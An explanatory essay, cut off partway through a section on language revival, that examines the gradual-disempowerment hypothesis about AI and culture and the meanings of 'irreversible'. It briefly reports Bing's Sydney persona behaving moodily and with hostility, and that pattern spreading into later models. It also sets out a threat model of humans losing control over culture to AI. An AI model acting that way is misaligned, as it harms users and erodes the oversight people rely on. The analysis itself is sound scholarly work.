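# What irreversibility means for cultural change driven by AI

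## What is the claim that AI could change culture irreversibly?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI systems take over the work that people do in each. Firms, governments and individuals would each hand over a little more of this work because it is cheaper or more pleasant to do so, until at some point they could no longer take it back. This doesn't require a powerful AI system to break free and seize control fairly suddenly, as in the older picture of an AI disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept and covers culture in its own section, alongside the economy and the state.

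Culture differs from the other two cases because most of what human cultures once contained, including the songs, gods and jokes of many thousands of years, has vanished for good, and few people would say that this disempowered humanity. So the claim that AI could change culture irreversibly, and that this would be a disaster, must mean more than that some things will disappear. For Kulveit and colleagues, the rest of the claim depends on their view of how culture works.

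### Ideas and their human hosts

They use "culture" broadly to include beliefs, practices, values and all art and media. A recipe, a religion, a pop song and the belief that individuals have rights are all part of culture. A population's cultural state is what its culture contains at a given time, so it changes whenever a new song catches on or an old one is forgotten.

Kulveit and colleagues explain these shifts using the theory of cultural evolution, chiefly the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. In this theory, ideas and practices are variants that compete to spread, somewhat as genes do. They compete because people have limited memory and attention. People repeat some ideas and practices more than others, and the ones they stop repeating die out.

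Some cultural variants, such as recipes, crafts, money and customs for settling quarrels, spread because they help the people who hold them. Others spread like parasites, by exploiting weaknesses in human psychology or by coercion. Until now, both kinds have needed human hosts. This favored useful variants, because the communities that held them tended to survive and grow. It also limited the spread of harmful ones, because a practice that badly damaged its own community typically disappeared when that community lost out to others.

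Cultures could do great harm before reaching this limit. Kulveit and colleagues call it a kind of guardrail but admit that it was far from perfect, noting that ideologies have driven people to murder, suicide and genocide. It was also imprecise, because a community can lose out to neighbours with better weapons, whatever its own customs are like. The dependence on hosts therefore supports only the modest claim that a culture could become only so harmful and still persist, since it had to leave enough people alive and functioning to carry it on.

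Culture changes through selection, but people also steer it on purpose. They teach, criticise, moderate what others publish and promote some values over others. This takes an ability we can call the capacity to revise culture, which means being able to notice what their culture is becoming, judge it, and change it with lasting effect.

### When the host need not be human

The printing press and the video camera changed culture enormously, but people still had to write the books and shoot the videos. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thinking in all its roles in cultural evolution. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) divides these roles into production, selection and participation. For example, an AI system can compose a song, a recommendation system can determine who hears it, and an AI companion can discuss it with the listener. Friends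 and parents used to have those conversations, in which people pick up and test many of their values.

All of this could happen without anyone being forced. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others. AI-made work costs little and adapts to the individual user. Once much of a society's conversation runs through AI, staying out becomes difficult.

If AI systems did most of the work of creating, selecting and passing on culture, different cultural variants would spread. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that selection might favour whatever AI systems can easily understand and transmit, or whatever benefits them. Their early example is Sydney, a persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and was moody, defensive about its identity and at times hostile. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, which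 is how, on their account, the pattern entered the training data of later models. Unrelated models such as Llama 3.1 now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

Sahoo calls the episode a small-scale case of memetic capture, his term for a process in which AI displaces people from shaping culture and people can no longer recognise that it has done so. Sydney fits the second half of that definition very badly, because people noticed it at once and AI companies now usually adjust their public models to keep it from coming back. The episode is better evidence for the narrower claim that a pattern can pass from one AI system to others without anybody planning it.

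The speed of cultural change is a separate worry, even if selection keeps favouring what people like. AI systems can produce and test variants far faster than people can, so entertainment could quickly become more addictive and conspiracy theories more persuasive, while people take years to develop protective habits of suspicion, as they did with spam email.

The most important step in the argument is that AI could remove a limit on how much harm an ideology can do. An ideology that ruined its followers used to run out of them, but AI systems might keep one in circulation without followers. That would require AI systems that go on spreading a culture even if too few people are left to support it. This is a demanding condition, and Kulveit and colleagues place it among their extreme cases. But in their argument, it is also what sets AI apart from earlier media such as print and film.

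Sahoo adds that people tend not to notice a cultural loss. They notice when they can't find work or when their vote stops counting, but culture shapes what they want, so a drift in culture may feel to them like a change of taste. Kulveit and colleagues raise the same difficulty in a footnote and answer that one can still compare how different cultural patterns affect people's welfare.

### How much of culture AI already makes

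In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimate only 10% for English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams used the same archive and the detection program Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages that the program flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English and corrected for pages that detectors miss or wrongly flag. This probably explains much of the gap, though the two teams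 also sampled differently. The estimate is uncertain, since it can more than double depending on the method, but both series rise over time.

AI's share of new writing differs from its share of all existing pages. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a count by the firm Graphite in which articles written mainly by AI have stayed at around half of all new English-language articles since early 2025. Counting pages also doesn't measure how much AI text people read. Visokay and colleagues find AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least connected part of the web, which includes sites for dog-walking services and roofing contractors, against 11.6% on the few hundred sites at the web's centre.

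Music shows the difference between what AI makes and what people play more clearly. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. They account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent. The share is low partly because Deezer excludes every track its detector catches from recommendations and editorial playlists. In Sahoo's terms, AI has gone a long way in production, while selection is partly algorithmic but follows a rule that people chose and could change at any time.

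Listeners are less well informed than that suggests. In an Ipsos survey commissioned by Deezer (2026), 74% of streaming users did not think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track. These figures come from different groups, a single track was enough to be counted, and Deezer has a reason to publicise the gap because it licenses its detector to others. Still, people who can't tell what they are listening to are badly placed to judge where music is going, which gives Sahoo's worry some support.

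### What "effectively irreversible" refers to

Kulveit and colleagues make much the same argument about the economy, the state and culture. The economy has served people largely because it needed their labour, and their wages gave them money to spend. States have had to heed their citizens because they needed taxes, soldiers and willing officials. Culture has had to suit the people who carry it well enough for them to survive. Once AI can fill these roles, the need for people disappears, along with much of the pressure to serve them. Losses in one system also spread to the others, and remedies can backfire. For example, a state that steps in to protect its citizens from AI-made culture gains power over how they understand the world.

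Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out conflict, organised resistance, and the many ways in which societies have redirected a technology after seeing its effects. This is not quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies with growing economic power would use it to push policy and public opinion the other way. This explains how resistance could fail but not how likely it is to fail, and the claim of irreversibility depends on that likelihood.

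The paper's wording varies. The abstract uses both "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems" and "permanent disempowerment" in one sentence. The executive summary describes the disempowerment as "global and permanent", the introduction refers to "an irrecoverable loss of potential", and in the conclusion, humanity may end up in "a position from which it is impossible to recover". *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, keeps the abstract's wording.

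The paper, including its appendix, never defines its terms for permanence, although "effectively irreversible" and "impossible to recover" mean different things. It lists the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised among the questions for future research. The section on culture uses none of these terms. It says that people would be far less able to steer the evolution of culture and that, at the extreme, human culture might dissolve as a meaningful category, but it doesn't discuss whether people could recover from this. A reader therefore has to piece together the claim that AI could change culture irreversibly, taking the mechanism from the section on culture and the permanence from the paper's overall framing. That framing describes the permanent loss of influence, potential, or a position from which to recover, but never of a particular body of stories, customs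 or beliefs.

The permanence matters because Kulveit and colleagues claim that the outcome would be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", as the Alignment Forum quotes him. An existential catastrophe is such an outcome actually happening. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is possible, since people need a good deal of the world's resources to live and would no longer control them. But their claim does not depend on extinction. People in a disempowered world might survive, even in comfort, and the catastrophe would then be the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A dreadful culture that people threw off after three centuries would not meet the definition, at least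 if their prospects afterwards were as good as before.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as a state in which humanity has permanently lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic mechanism for restoring that influence. It treats a gradual loss of agency as existential only when both conditions hold. This definition goes further than Kulveit and colleagues' account because it includes the means of recovery. But it depends on the word "realistic", and deciding which mechanisms are realistic is the hard part. It is also circular, because it uses "permanently" to define "permanent".

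### Two towns

An invented example helps to keep apart two things that a person might mean by saying that a culture has changed irreversibly.

In town A, parents gave their children AI companions, and the companions told stories of their own. The children liked these stories better than the old ones. Two generations later, nobody remembers the old stories, and nobody wrote them down. But parents can still invent stories. They listen to the companions' stories, argue about whether they are any good, and switch the companions off when they decide they aren't.

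Town B has lost none of its old stories. An AI system archives them all and recites them to the children every evening, word for word. But nobody in town B can compose a new story, choose which old ones the children hear, or change a line in any of them. This example leaves the reason open. A law might forbid it, or people might have lost the skill and the habit of judging.

Town A has lost a cultural state. That loss is final unless a copy turns up, and the people who live there may be sorry about it. Town B has kept its cultural state but lost the capacity to revise its culture. A visitor with a list of the old stories would find all of them in town B and none in town A. One measure that Kulveit and colleagues propose for tracking disempowerment is the share of widely consumed content that people rather than AI created. An official using that measure would also find town B in good order,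 up to a point, because people made every story its children hear.

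## What can "irreversible" mean?

In one sense, everything that happens is irreversible, because time runs one way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) starts from this point in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he can never use that afternoon for work. A couple who divorce will always have been married for those years. A family that spends an evening with an AI companion can't spend that evening any other way. In this sense, the claim that AI changes culture irreversibly would be true but uninformative.

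Sunstein argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how narrowly someone describes it. If a government builds a highway in May, nobody can use that land for anything else that May, but the government can tear the highway up later. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, also see the opposite problem, that almost no change would count as irreversible if people had unlimited time, energy and resources to undo it. A useful definition has to put some limit on the time or the means.

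Even with such a limit, an irreversible change need not be bad. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet people take no special precautions to prevent it. Pols and Romijn mention education as a lasting change that may well be an improvement. Permanence makes a harm worse, but someone who objects to a cultural change because it is permanent still has to show that it is harmful.

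### Senses from physics, medicine and economics

The philosopher Neil Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. He focuses on writing about sustainable development and the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full proof is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. For each sense, he identifies what kinds of things it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative.

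In thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, an irreversible process is one that never runs backwards on its own, such as milk spreading through coffee. The word is neutral there, and it covers practically everything, since complete reversibility is an idealisation that no real process reaches. Applied to culture, this sense raises the problem of Jones's afternoon again.

In ordinary medical use, damage is irreversible if the body won't heal it and doctors can't repair it. This sense assumes a healthy state that the patient has reason to want back. What counts as irreversible also changes as medicine improves. Blindness from cataracts, for example, was permanent until surgeons learned to remove the clouded lens. Someone who calls a cultural change irreversible in this sense is assuming that the earlier culture was the healthy one, and that assumption needs its own defence.

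Economists usually call an investment irreversible when its costs are sunk, meaning the investor can't get the money back. A firm can sell the bonds it bought, but it can't sell last year's advertising campaign, and its used office computers will fetch much less than it paid. So in economics irreversibility comes in degrees. If a broadcaster dismisses its writers and buys an AI system, it can resell the system for part of the price, but it can't sell the experience the writers gained over years of learning to work together.

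Sunstein argues that environmentalists who worry about irreversibility have two separate concerns. The first is lost flexibility. When people don't yet know how bad a harm will be, it is worth paying something to keep the ability to prevent it later. He thinks this concern fits climate change best. The second is the loss of things that are different in quality from anything that could replace them, and extinction is his main case. Someone who mourns the loss of tigers isn't thinking of them as a sum of money or as an option that might have proved valuable. People who receive something else in exchange have still lost something that the exchange did not replace. Such goods aren't infinitely valuable, though, since people trade them against others all the time and will pay only so much to protect a species.

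A loss may count as irreversible even when people bring something back. Sunstein cites the view from environmental ethics that an artificial watercourse is no adequate substitute for a wild river, because part of the river's value lay in its origins and history. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he also counts a loss as irreparable when remedies exist but are inadequate.

Both conceptions apply to culture. Town A's vanished stories are a distinctive loss, as in the tiger example, while town B has lost flexibility. The prospect of losing flexibility is a reason to pay a premium now, and people can estimate how large that premium should be. But Sunstein admits that the loss of something distinctive doesn't point to any particular policy. It only rules out treating the loss as just another cost.

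### Relative and categorical irreversibility

Scientists who study environmental change often use "irreversible" without defining it. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) searched a database that returned 14,705 records and read 996 articles in full. In 91 of them, the idea played a key part in the argument or the findings, but only about a quarter of those 91 defined it. Another 319 articles used the words in passing, more than a third of them to give a warning.

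The review leaves out research that focuses mainly on human societies, so it can't show how writers on culture use the word. It does show that a field can use the word for decades, and base that use on real measurements, while readers still have to guess what it means. So it is fairly normal that *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't define the word.

Buhr and colleagues found two main uses of "irreversible". Some scientists call a change irreversible relative to a scale that matters to people, for example when an ice sheet would need many thousands of years to grow back. Others use the word categorically, for an end from which no return is possible. Extinction is the standard case. The review also lists heavy water pollution as categorical, which is odd because people have cleaned up some very dirty rivers.

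The line between categorical and relative irreversibility depends partly on technology. Buhr and colleagues mention that some people hope to bring back extinct species by technical means. If they succeeded, extinction would have been irreversible only relative to the means of earlier generations. A claim of categorical irreversibility is therefore also a prediction about everything people will ever be able to do, which is very hard to support. Relative claims are easier to support, but they are meaningless without a stated scale.

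Whether a change counts as irreversible can depend on the timescale used to judge it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, called a changed state irreversible in its fifth assessment report if natural recovery would take much longer than the change had. Its definition in the sixth report instead compares recovery time with whatever timescale is of interest. If AI-written songs displaced a local style of singing within five years, and the style needed thirty years to recover, the loss would be irreversible under the older definition because thirty years is much longer than five. It would be reversible under the newer definition if the timescale of interest were a century.

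Buhr and colleagues discuss two influential studies of climate tipping points that set out two such timescales, a "political" horizon of less than 100 years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or even 10,000 years. A cultural change that lasted three centuries would outlast everyone now alive and be irreversible on the political horizon, but not on the ethical one.

These definitions are also hard to apply to culture because both of the panel's versions refer to recovery through natural processes, without human help. A forest can regrow if people leave it alone, but a style of singing recovers only if somebody sings in it. For culture, we therefore have to ask who would revive what was lost and whether they would want to, as well as how long recovery would take.

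### Hysteresis

Some changes persist after their cause has gone. Scientists often illustrate this with a ball in a landscape of hollows. The ball's position represents the state of a system, such as how clear a lake is, and the shape of the ground represents outside conditions, such as how much fertiliser washes into the lake.

Suppose the landscape has two hollows, one for clear water and one for murky water, with a ridge between them. The ball starts in the clear hollow. If a small disturbance, such as a storm, pushes it a little way up the side, it rolls back. But as more fertiliser enters the lake, the clear hollow becomes shallower, until it flattens out and the ball rolls down into the murky one. If the farmers go back to their old level of fertiliser, the clear hollow reappears, but the ball stays where it is because the ridge is in the way. This is called hysteresis, which means that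 returning the cause to its old level isn't enough to return the system to its old state. The farmers would have to cut their fertiliser much further, until the murky hollow flattened out. Or someone could push the ball over the ridge, perhaps by removing the phosphorus that has built up in the lake.

Real lakes show why the ridge exists. According to *Resilience and Restoration of Lakes* (1997), several processes keep a healthy lake healthy. Wetlands and shore forests, for example, hold back nutrients. In a degraded lake, other influences have taken their place, including runoff from farms and towns and the absence of the wetlands themselves. These influences keep the lake murky, and removing the original cause doesn't remove them.

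The same can happen to a craft. Suppose that in one town an evening with a human storyteller costs a family 10, an evening with an AI storyteller costs 50, and families choose whichever is cheaper. The humans can charge as little as 10 because apprentices learn on the job from someone who already knows the stories. The AI storyteller's price then drops every year. When it falls to 10, families begin to switch, and the human storytellers soon retire.

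Later the price of the AI storyteller rises to 20. The old storytellers would have done well at that price, but there are none left. Anyone taking up the craft now has to learn it from scratch, without a master or a paying audience, and must charge 40 an evening to recover the cost. So human storytelling ends at a price of 10 and returns only at a price of 40. In between, whether the town has storytellers depends on the price's history. At 20, for example, they are still working if the price fell from 50, but gone if it rose from 8.

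The town could tax AI storytelling until an evening costs 40, or it could pay newcomers the missing 20 an evening. Either measure would need to last only one generation. Once some people earn a living as storytellers, their apprentices learn on the job again, the cost falls back to 10, and the craft survives without help at an AI price of 20. A town that looked only at the price would wrongly conclude that human storytelling had no future there.

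Scientists would disagree about whether to call the loss of the storytellers irreversible. Buhr and colleagues quote a definition by the climate scientist Tim Lenton (2014), for whom a change is irreversible if the system stays changed after the cause has gone back below the tipping point, so that recovery takes a larger reversal. On that definition, the town's loss is irreversible. Other ecologists call this hysteresis, and keep the word "irreversible" for cases in which no shift in conditions, however large, brings the old state back. In their terms, the town's loss is hysteretic. It would become irreversible if, say, people could learn the craft only from a living master, because then no price would be high enough to bring it back. A 2021 study of ice sheets uses "irreversible" for changes that a larger reversal can undo and "permanently irreversible" for changes that no reversal can undo.

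The storytelling example assumes that families still like human stories as much as before, so their choice depends on price. But if children who grew up with AI stories found a human teller slow and dull, a price of 40 wouldn't bring the storytellers back either. People's preferences would then be part of the ridge.

### The cost of restoration

Hysteresis suggests measuring how reversible a change is by the cost of undoing it. In *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (2004), the mathematician Sophie Martin calculated this cost, again for a lake. She used viability theory, a branch of mathematics about whether someone can steer a changing system to keep it within given limits.

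Martin first chooses a property that the lake should have, such as a phosphorus level below some maximum while farmers can still use a certain minimum of fertiliser. She then finds all the conditions of the lake from which at least one course of action would preserve that property indefinitely. Next she imagines a disturbance, in this case a sudden rise in phosphorus. If it pushes the lake out of the safe conditions, she looks for the lowest-cost course of action that brings it back. Resilience is the inverse of this cost, so it is infinite if restoration costs nothing and zero if no course of action works, since the cost is then infinite.

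One advantage of this approach is that it puts reversible, hysteretic and irreversible cases on a single scale. Martin ran her model for a hysteretic lake and for an irreversible one. The irreversible lake has a region where resilience is zero, and everywhere else the model gives a cost. This fits Sunstein's suggestion that reversibility may be a continuum, and that the useful question is how much it would cost to undo a change.

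But any cost falls on someone, and people disagree about which costs to include. *Lake eutrophication*, a paper that builds on Martin's framework, notes that a clear lake has a high economic value, while farmers have an economic interest in the nutrients that would spoil it. Martin uses two cost functions, and there would be many more candidates for culture. A tax on AI storytelling costs families money, a ban limits their freedom, and a campaign to change children's tastes might have a cost that is harder to name.

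Buhr and colleagues add that people sometimes call an effect "irreversible" because they have judged that reversing it isn't worth the money. That judgement may be reasonable, but it doesn't mean that nobody could reverse the effect. If the council of the town without storytellers announces that the craft can't come back, the council may only mean that it won't pay 20 an evening.

### Return to what?

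Martin's method tests whether the lake regains the chosen property, which it could do without returning to the exact condition it was in before. The climate research that Buhr and colleagues reviewed contains both approaches. In 2022, one team defined reversibility as the ability of the climate system to return to its initial state. On a plot of the climate's state against the amount of carbon dioxide as it rises and then falls, a reversible change makes a closed loop and an irreversible one leaves a gap. Another team that year called an aspect of the climate reversible if it ends up within the normal range of variation of a comparison case, in which the world emits the same total amount of carbon without overshooting and having to remove some of it.

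A culture never returns to an exact earlier state, because even people who revived every old custom would differ from their ancestors in having revived them. That test would make every cultural change irreversible, and the word would again be uninformative. Returning to within a range of states is a more sensible test, but then somebody has to choose the comparison. Cultures also change without AI, so comparing the culture of 2060 with that of 2020 would attribute forty years of ordinary change to AI. The fairer comparison is with the culture people would have had in 2060 without AI, but nobody can observe that culture, and no agreed model could simulate it.

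Asking about a property avoids much of this trouble. We can check whether a town has working storytellers, whether its children can understand their grandparents' language, or whether its people can still reject a story they dislike, even if the town's stories have changed. But the result largely depends on which property we choose. A town that has replaced all its old stories with new human ones has recovered completely if the property is "people here tell stories", but not at all if it is "people here tell the old stories". The choice depends on what people value and why, so we can't make it by calculation.

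The property also has to last. A later paper, *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* (2013), defines resilience as recovering and keeping a property, and separates rare, strong shocks from the weaker uncertainty that is always present. A summer storytelling festival would meet the test for a week, but if the tellers then went back to other jobs, storytelling would return to its earlier state.

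### Option value

Sunstein traces his idea of lost flexibility to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 imagined a decision about a virgin redwood forest. The authorities can preserve it for recreation or open it to logging, which would destroy it permanently. They don't yet know how much either choice is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that it is then worth paying something to wait for the missing information, and that the expected benefits of logging should be reduced to reflect the options it destroys. Fisher later named three conditions for favoring the reversible choice in this way: uncertainty about costs and benefits, a prospect of learning more over time, and at least one choice that can't be undone.

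Suppose a town is considering whether to hand its storytelling over to AI. In the first years this would bring a gain of 10, mostly in money and convenience. Later it is equally likely to bring another 10 or a loss of 30, for instance because children stop spending time with their grandparents. The town can also wait. It then gives up the gain of the first years, watches how other towns get on, and switches only if the news is good. Each expected total below is the gain of the first years plus half of each later outcome.

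| The town's choice | First years | Later, if AI proves good | Later, if AI proves bad | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch now, and it can switch back | 10 | 10 | 0 (it switches back) | 15 |
| Switch now, and it can't switch back | 10 | 10 | −30 | 0 |
| Switch now, and it could switch back but no longer sees a loss | 10 | 10 | −30 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 (it never switches) | 5 |

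If the town can switch back, it should switch at once, since it gains 10 and learns the truth anyway. If it can't, waiting is better by 5. This 5 is the option value, the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. Someone who compared only a permanent switch with never switching would miss it, because both are worth 0.

In most real cases, switching back is possible but costs something, and the town pays that cost only in the bad case, which happens half the time. At a cost of 12, switching now is worth 15 minus 6, or 9, which still beats waiting. At a cost of 20, switching now and waiting are worth the same. At a cost of 25, the town should wait, just as it should if the change were permanent, even though it could still undo the change and would be right to do so in the bad case.

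The example also assumes that the town can learn by watching others. If every town switched in the same year, or if the effects depended on local customs, the town would learn nothing by waiting. At the odds given it should then never switch, so waiting would be worth 0. In that case a small trial that the town could stop would be worth more than either a full switch or a long wait. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. A trial with a firm end date would be a modest option of this kind.

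The third row matters most for culture. The town could switch back, since the storytellers have kept their skills and no law prevents it. But the children who grew up with AI stories don't miss the time with their grandparents, because they never knew it as something worth having. Today's town would call the change a loss of 30, but the children see nothing wrong with it. So they never switch back, and by the standard the town held when it made the decision, the result is the same as if it had been unable to.

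Waiting can be the better choice even if it isn't certain that people will stop recognising the loss. If there is an even chance that they will still recognise it, switching now is worth 7.5, which is better than waiting. The two options are equal when the chance is one in three, and below that the town should wait, however easy it would be to switch back. The value of an assurance that "we can always turn it off" therefore depends on how likely people are to want to do so later.

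People can also fail to undo things for more ordinary reasons. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, on an American law that requires officials to study a project's environmental effects before deciding on it. Breyer argued that a court might have to stop a project until the study was done, because administrators are less likely to tear down a nearly complete project than one they have just started. He attributed this partly to the psychology of decision-makers. They can be reluctant to tear a project down because it is already partly built, even if their views on the environment haven't changed.

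In the third row, however, the standard has changed, and the arithmetic works only if the later town judges by the same values as the earlier one. Suppose the children count the later outcome as a gain of 10 in either case. By their standard, switching was worth 20, more than any result in the table, and their grandparents worried needlessly. They may be right, because people do learn that they feared something harmless. Or they may have undergone the unnoticed drift in wants that Sahoo describes. The numbers fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires some account of what it is to judge a culture well.

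### The costs of waiting

The town that waits permanently loses the 10 from the first years. Sunstein's main caution about his own principle is that there may be permanent losses on every side, so we are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Cutting greenhouse gases means spending money on equipment that nobody can fully resell, and it may lead to more nuclear power, which also has irreversible risks. In one American case, environmentalists sought to stop the use of a logging road, but loggers needed it to remove diseased trees that might otherwise have spread the infection through the forest. As Fisher says about the climate, it isn't clear in the abstract whether uncertainty is a reason to act sooner or later.

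Delaying the use of AI can also cause permanent losses. Some lonely people would spend years alone when an AI system could have kept them company. A minority language might lose its last fluent speakers before they could use AI tools to make a dictionary and recordings. Those who urge delay overlook such losses if they count only the permanent losses from switching, and enthusiasts make the opposite mistake if they count only the losses from waiting. In the example, the loss is 10 from a needless delay and 20 from a bad permanent switch, after subtracting the early gain. With some other numbers, the town should go ahead.

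Sunstein also reports that economists argue for delaying action on climate change because later generations will almost certainly be richer and know more, and so will be better able to deal with the problems they face. He answers that waiting may also leave them with fewer options. With culture, there is also a risk that later generations will be worse judges of the problem. If people fear losing the ability to judge their own culture, later generations may well be richer and still be worse at judging it. The argument works for a damaged forest because the damage leaves the judgement of the people who must repair it more or less intact.

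Flexibility isn't always worth having, either. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. Sunstein calls this benefit "precommitment value" and points out that a constitution works similarly, by taking some choices away from later majorities. A town in the situation described in the third row might reasonably decide now that the AI storytellers will stop after ten years unless a majority votes to keep them, or that schools must always employ human tellers. Such rules would make some choices harder for later residents, but they may help preserve those residents' ability to choose. If the town bound itself too tightly, though, nobody could revise the rules.

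### What a claim of irreversibility has to state

Pols and Romijn define irreversibility relative to the affected party, which may be a single person or all of humanity. A change is irreversible for that party if three conditions hold. Its effects will probably last at least as long as the party's lifetime. The party doesn't have, and can't acquire, the capacities and resources to undo them. And the change either destroys something the party has reason to think is irreplaceable or creates something that has no equivalent.

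Pols and Romijn call a change locally irreversible when it is irreversible for some people but not for others, and universally irreversible when all of humanity together couldn't undo it. Their main example comes from Tanzania, where the government gave foreign investors leases of up to 99 years on land that small farmers had used. Such a lease may not be irreversible for the country, since it eventually ends, but it is for a forty-year-old farmer. Similarly, a minority can't repeal a law that persecutes it, though the government can. They give the death of a language's last speaker as an example of a universally irreversible change.

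The definition has weak points. A lifetime is a clear measure for a farmer but not for a town or a religion, and for humanity as a whole it lasts until extinction. The definition also depends only on whether the party could get the means to reverse the change, so a change that a country could reverse by spending half its income for a decade counts the same as one it could reverse in an afternoon. It also ignores whether the party would still want to undo the change.

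A claim that something is irreversible should therefore state four things: what people would lose, who could undo the loss, at what cost, and within what time. For the storytellers, a complete claim might be that the town would lose its working storytellers, and that the council could bring them back in about one generation at a cost of 20 an evening. People can dispute each part with evidence. If the council no longer sees any reason to act, that belongs under who could undo the loss.

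*Gradual Disempowerment* states only the first of these four things, the loss of human influence. It leaves readers to assume that the party is humanity as a whole, and it gives no cost or time.

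## Can a past culture be restored?

Town A lost its old stories because, as far as anyone knew, nobody had written them down. Suppose a builder now finds a schoolteacher's notebook in an attic, with all the stories written in it. People could read the stories again, but that wouldn't restore the custom of parents telling them to children. Somebody would have to learn to tell the stories aloud from the written versions and guess at whatever the schoolteacher left out, perhaps the voices, or which stories people told only in winter. The children would also need free evenings, and they now spend their evenings with the AI companions.

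Restoring a cultural practice requires records, people who can still do it or can learn it, and conditions in which it has a use. Records and people can partly substitute for each other. For example, a town can revive its stories from one old storyteller with hardly any records, or from very good records with no storyteller. Nothing can make up for a lack of use for long, because people will learn a craft out of loyalty alone, but their children often won't.

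Even with all three, the town can't get back exactly what it had, because its people would know that the stories can die out and would treat them differently. The old tellers probably altered the stories all the time, but the new ones might not dare to change a line, since they have only the one notebook.

Linguists have argued for years about how much this kind of difference matters, because people have brought back languages that nobody spoke any more.

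### Hebrew

For nearly 1,800 years nobody used Hebrew as an everyday language, the linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann told the Royal Over-Seas League. Jews went on praying, reading and writing in it. Around the end of the nineteenth century, Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and other activists in Palestine set out to make it a spoken language again.

The people who revived Hebrew started with large advantages. They had the Bible and many centuries of later writing, and many of the settlers had learned to read Hebrew as boys. People arriving from different countries also needed a common language, so Hebrew was useful from the beginning. The result has lasted. Zuckermann and Holzman (2014), in *Let my people know!*, say that the language of modern Israel has been the mother tongue of most Israeli-born Jews for about a hundred years.

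Zuckermann disputes that this language is Hebrew. The revivalists wanted the Hebrew of Isaiah, he says, but they couldn't lose their mother tongues, such as Yiddish, Russian and Polish, and the languages fused at every level from grammar to vocabulary. Zuckermann (2009) concludes in *Hybridity versus Revivability* that language revivals in general are unlikely to succeed without some contribution from the revivalists' mother tongues, so we should expect them to produce hybrids. Much of the grammar is hard to trace to a single source, because a feature can have several causes at once. He prefers to call the language "Israeli", and Language Hat's *Hebrew or Israeli?* quotes his view that this name fits far better than "Modern Hebrew" or "Hebrew".

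The translator Hillel Halkin opposes this theory and accused Zuckermann of a political agenda. According to the language-learning company Babbel, some theorists think Modern Hebrew differs too much from earlier Hebrew to count as a revived language.

The dispute matters in Israeli schools, which aim to teach pupils to understand the Hebrew Bible. Zuckermann and Holzman say that most pupils fail to learn this, and they blame the belief that pupils already speak the Bible's language.

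The differences between Israeli and biblical Hebrew can't settle the question, though. English speakers can't read *Beowulf* without lessons, even though people have spoken English without a break since it was composed. Zuckermann would presumably reply that English drifted as each generation learned from the last, while Israeli began as a mixture. But English also took in a great deal of French after the Norman Conquest and kept its name. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how large a foreign share a language can have before it needs a new name.

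*A New Vision for Israeli Hebrew* (Zuckermann, 2006) describes a language as a collection of many people's ways of speaking, more like a species than an organism. Unlike an organism, which is either alive or dead, a population can mix with its neighbours and survive in part. On this view, the question of whether Hebrew came back doesn't need a yes-or-no answer.

### Myaamia

Myaamia, the language of the Miami people of the American Midwest, had a much worse start. The federal government forced the tribe to move to Oklahoma in 1867, where, according to *Reviving a Lost Indigenous Language* (Conti, 2022), it had no linguistic ties to the small neighboring tribes. The language went out of use in the 1960s or 1970s, according to *Eradicating the e-Word* by Wesley Leonard, a linguist and citizen of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma. The e-word is "extinct", which is what standard reference works called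 Myaamia.

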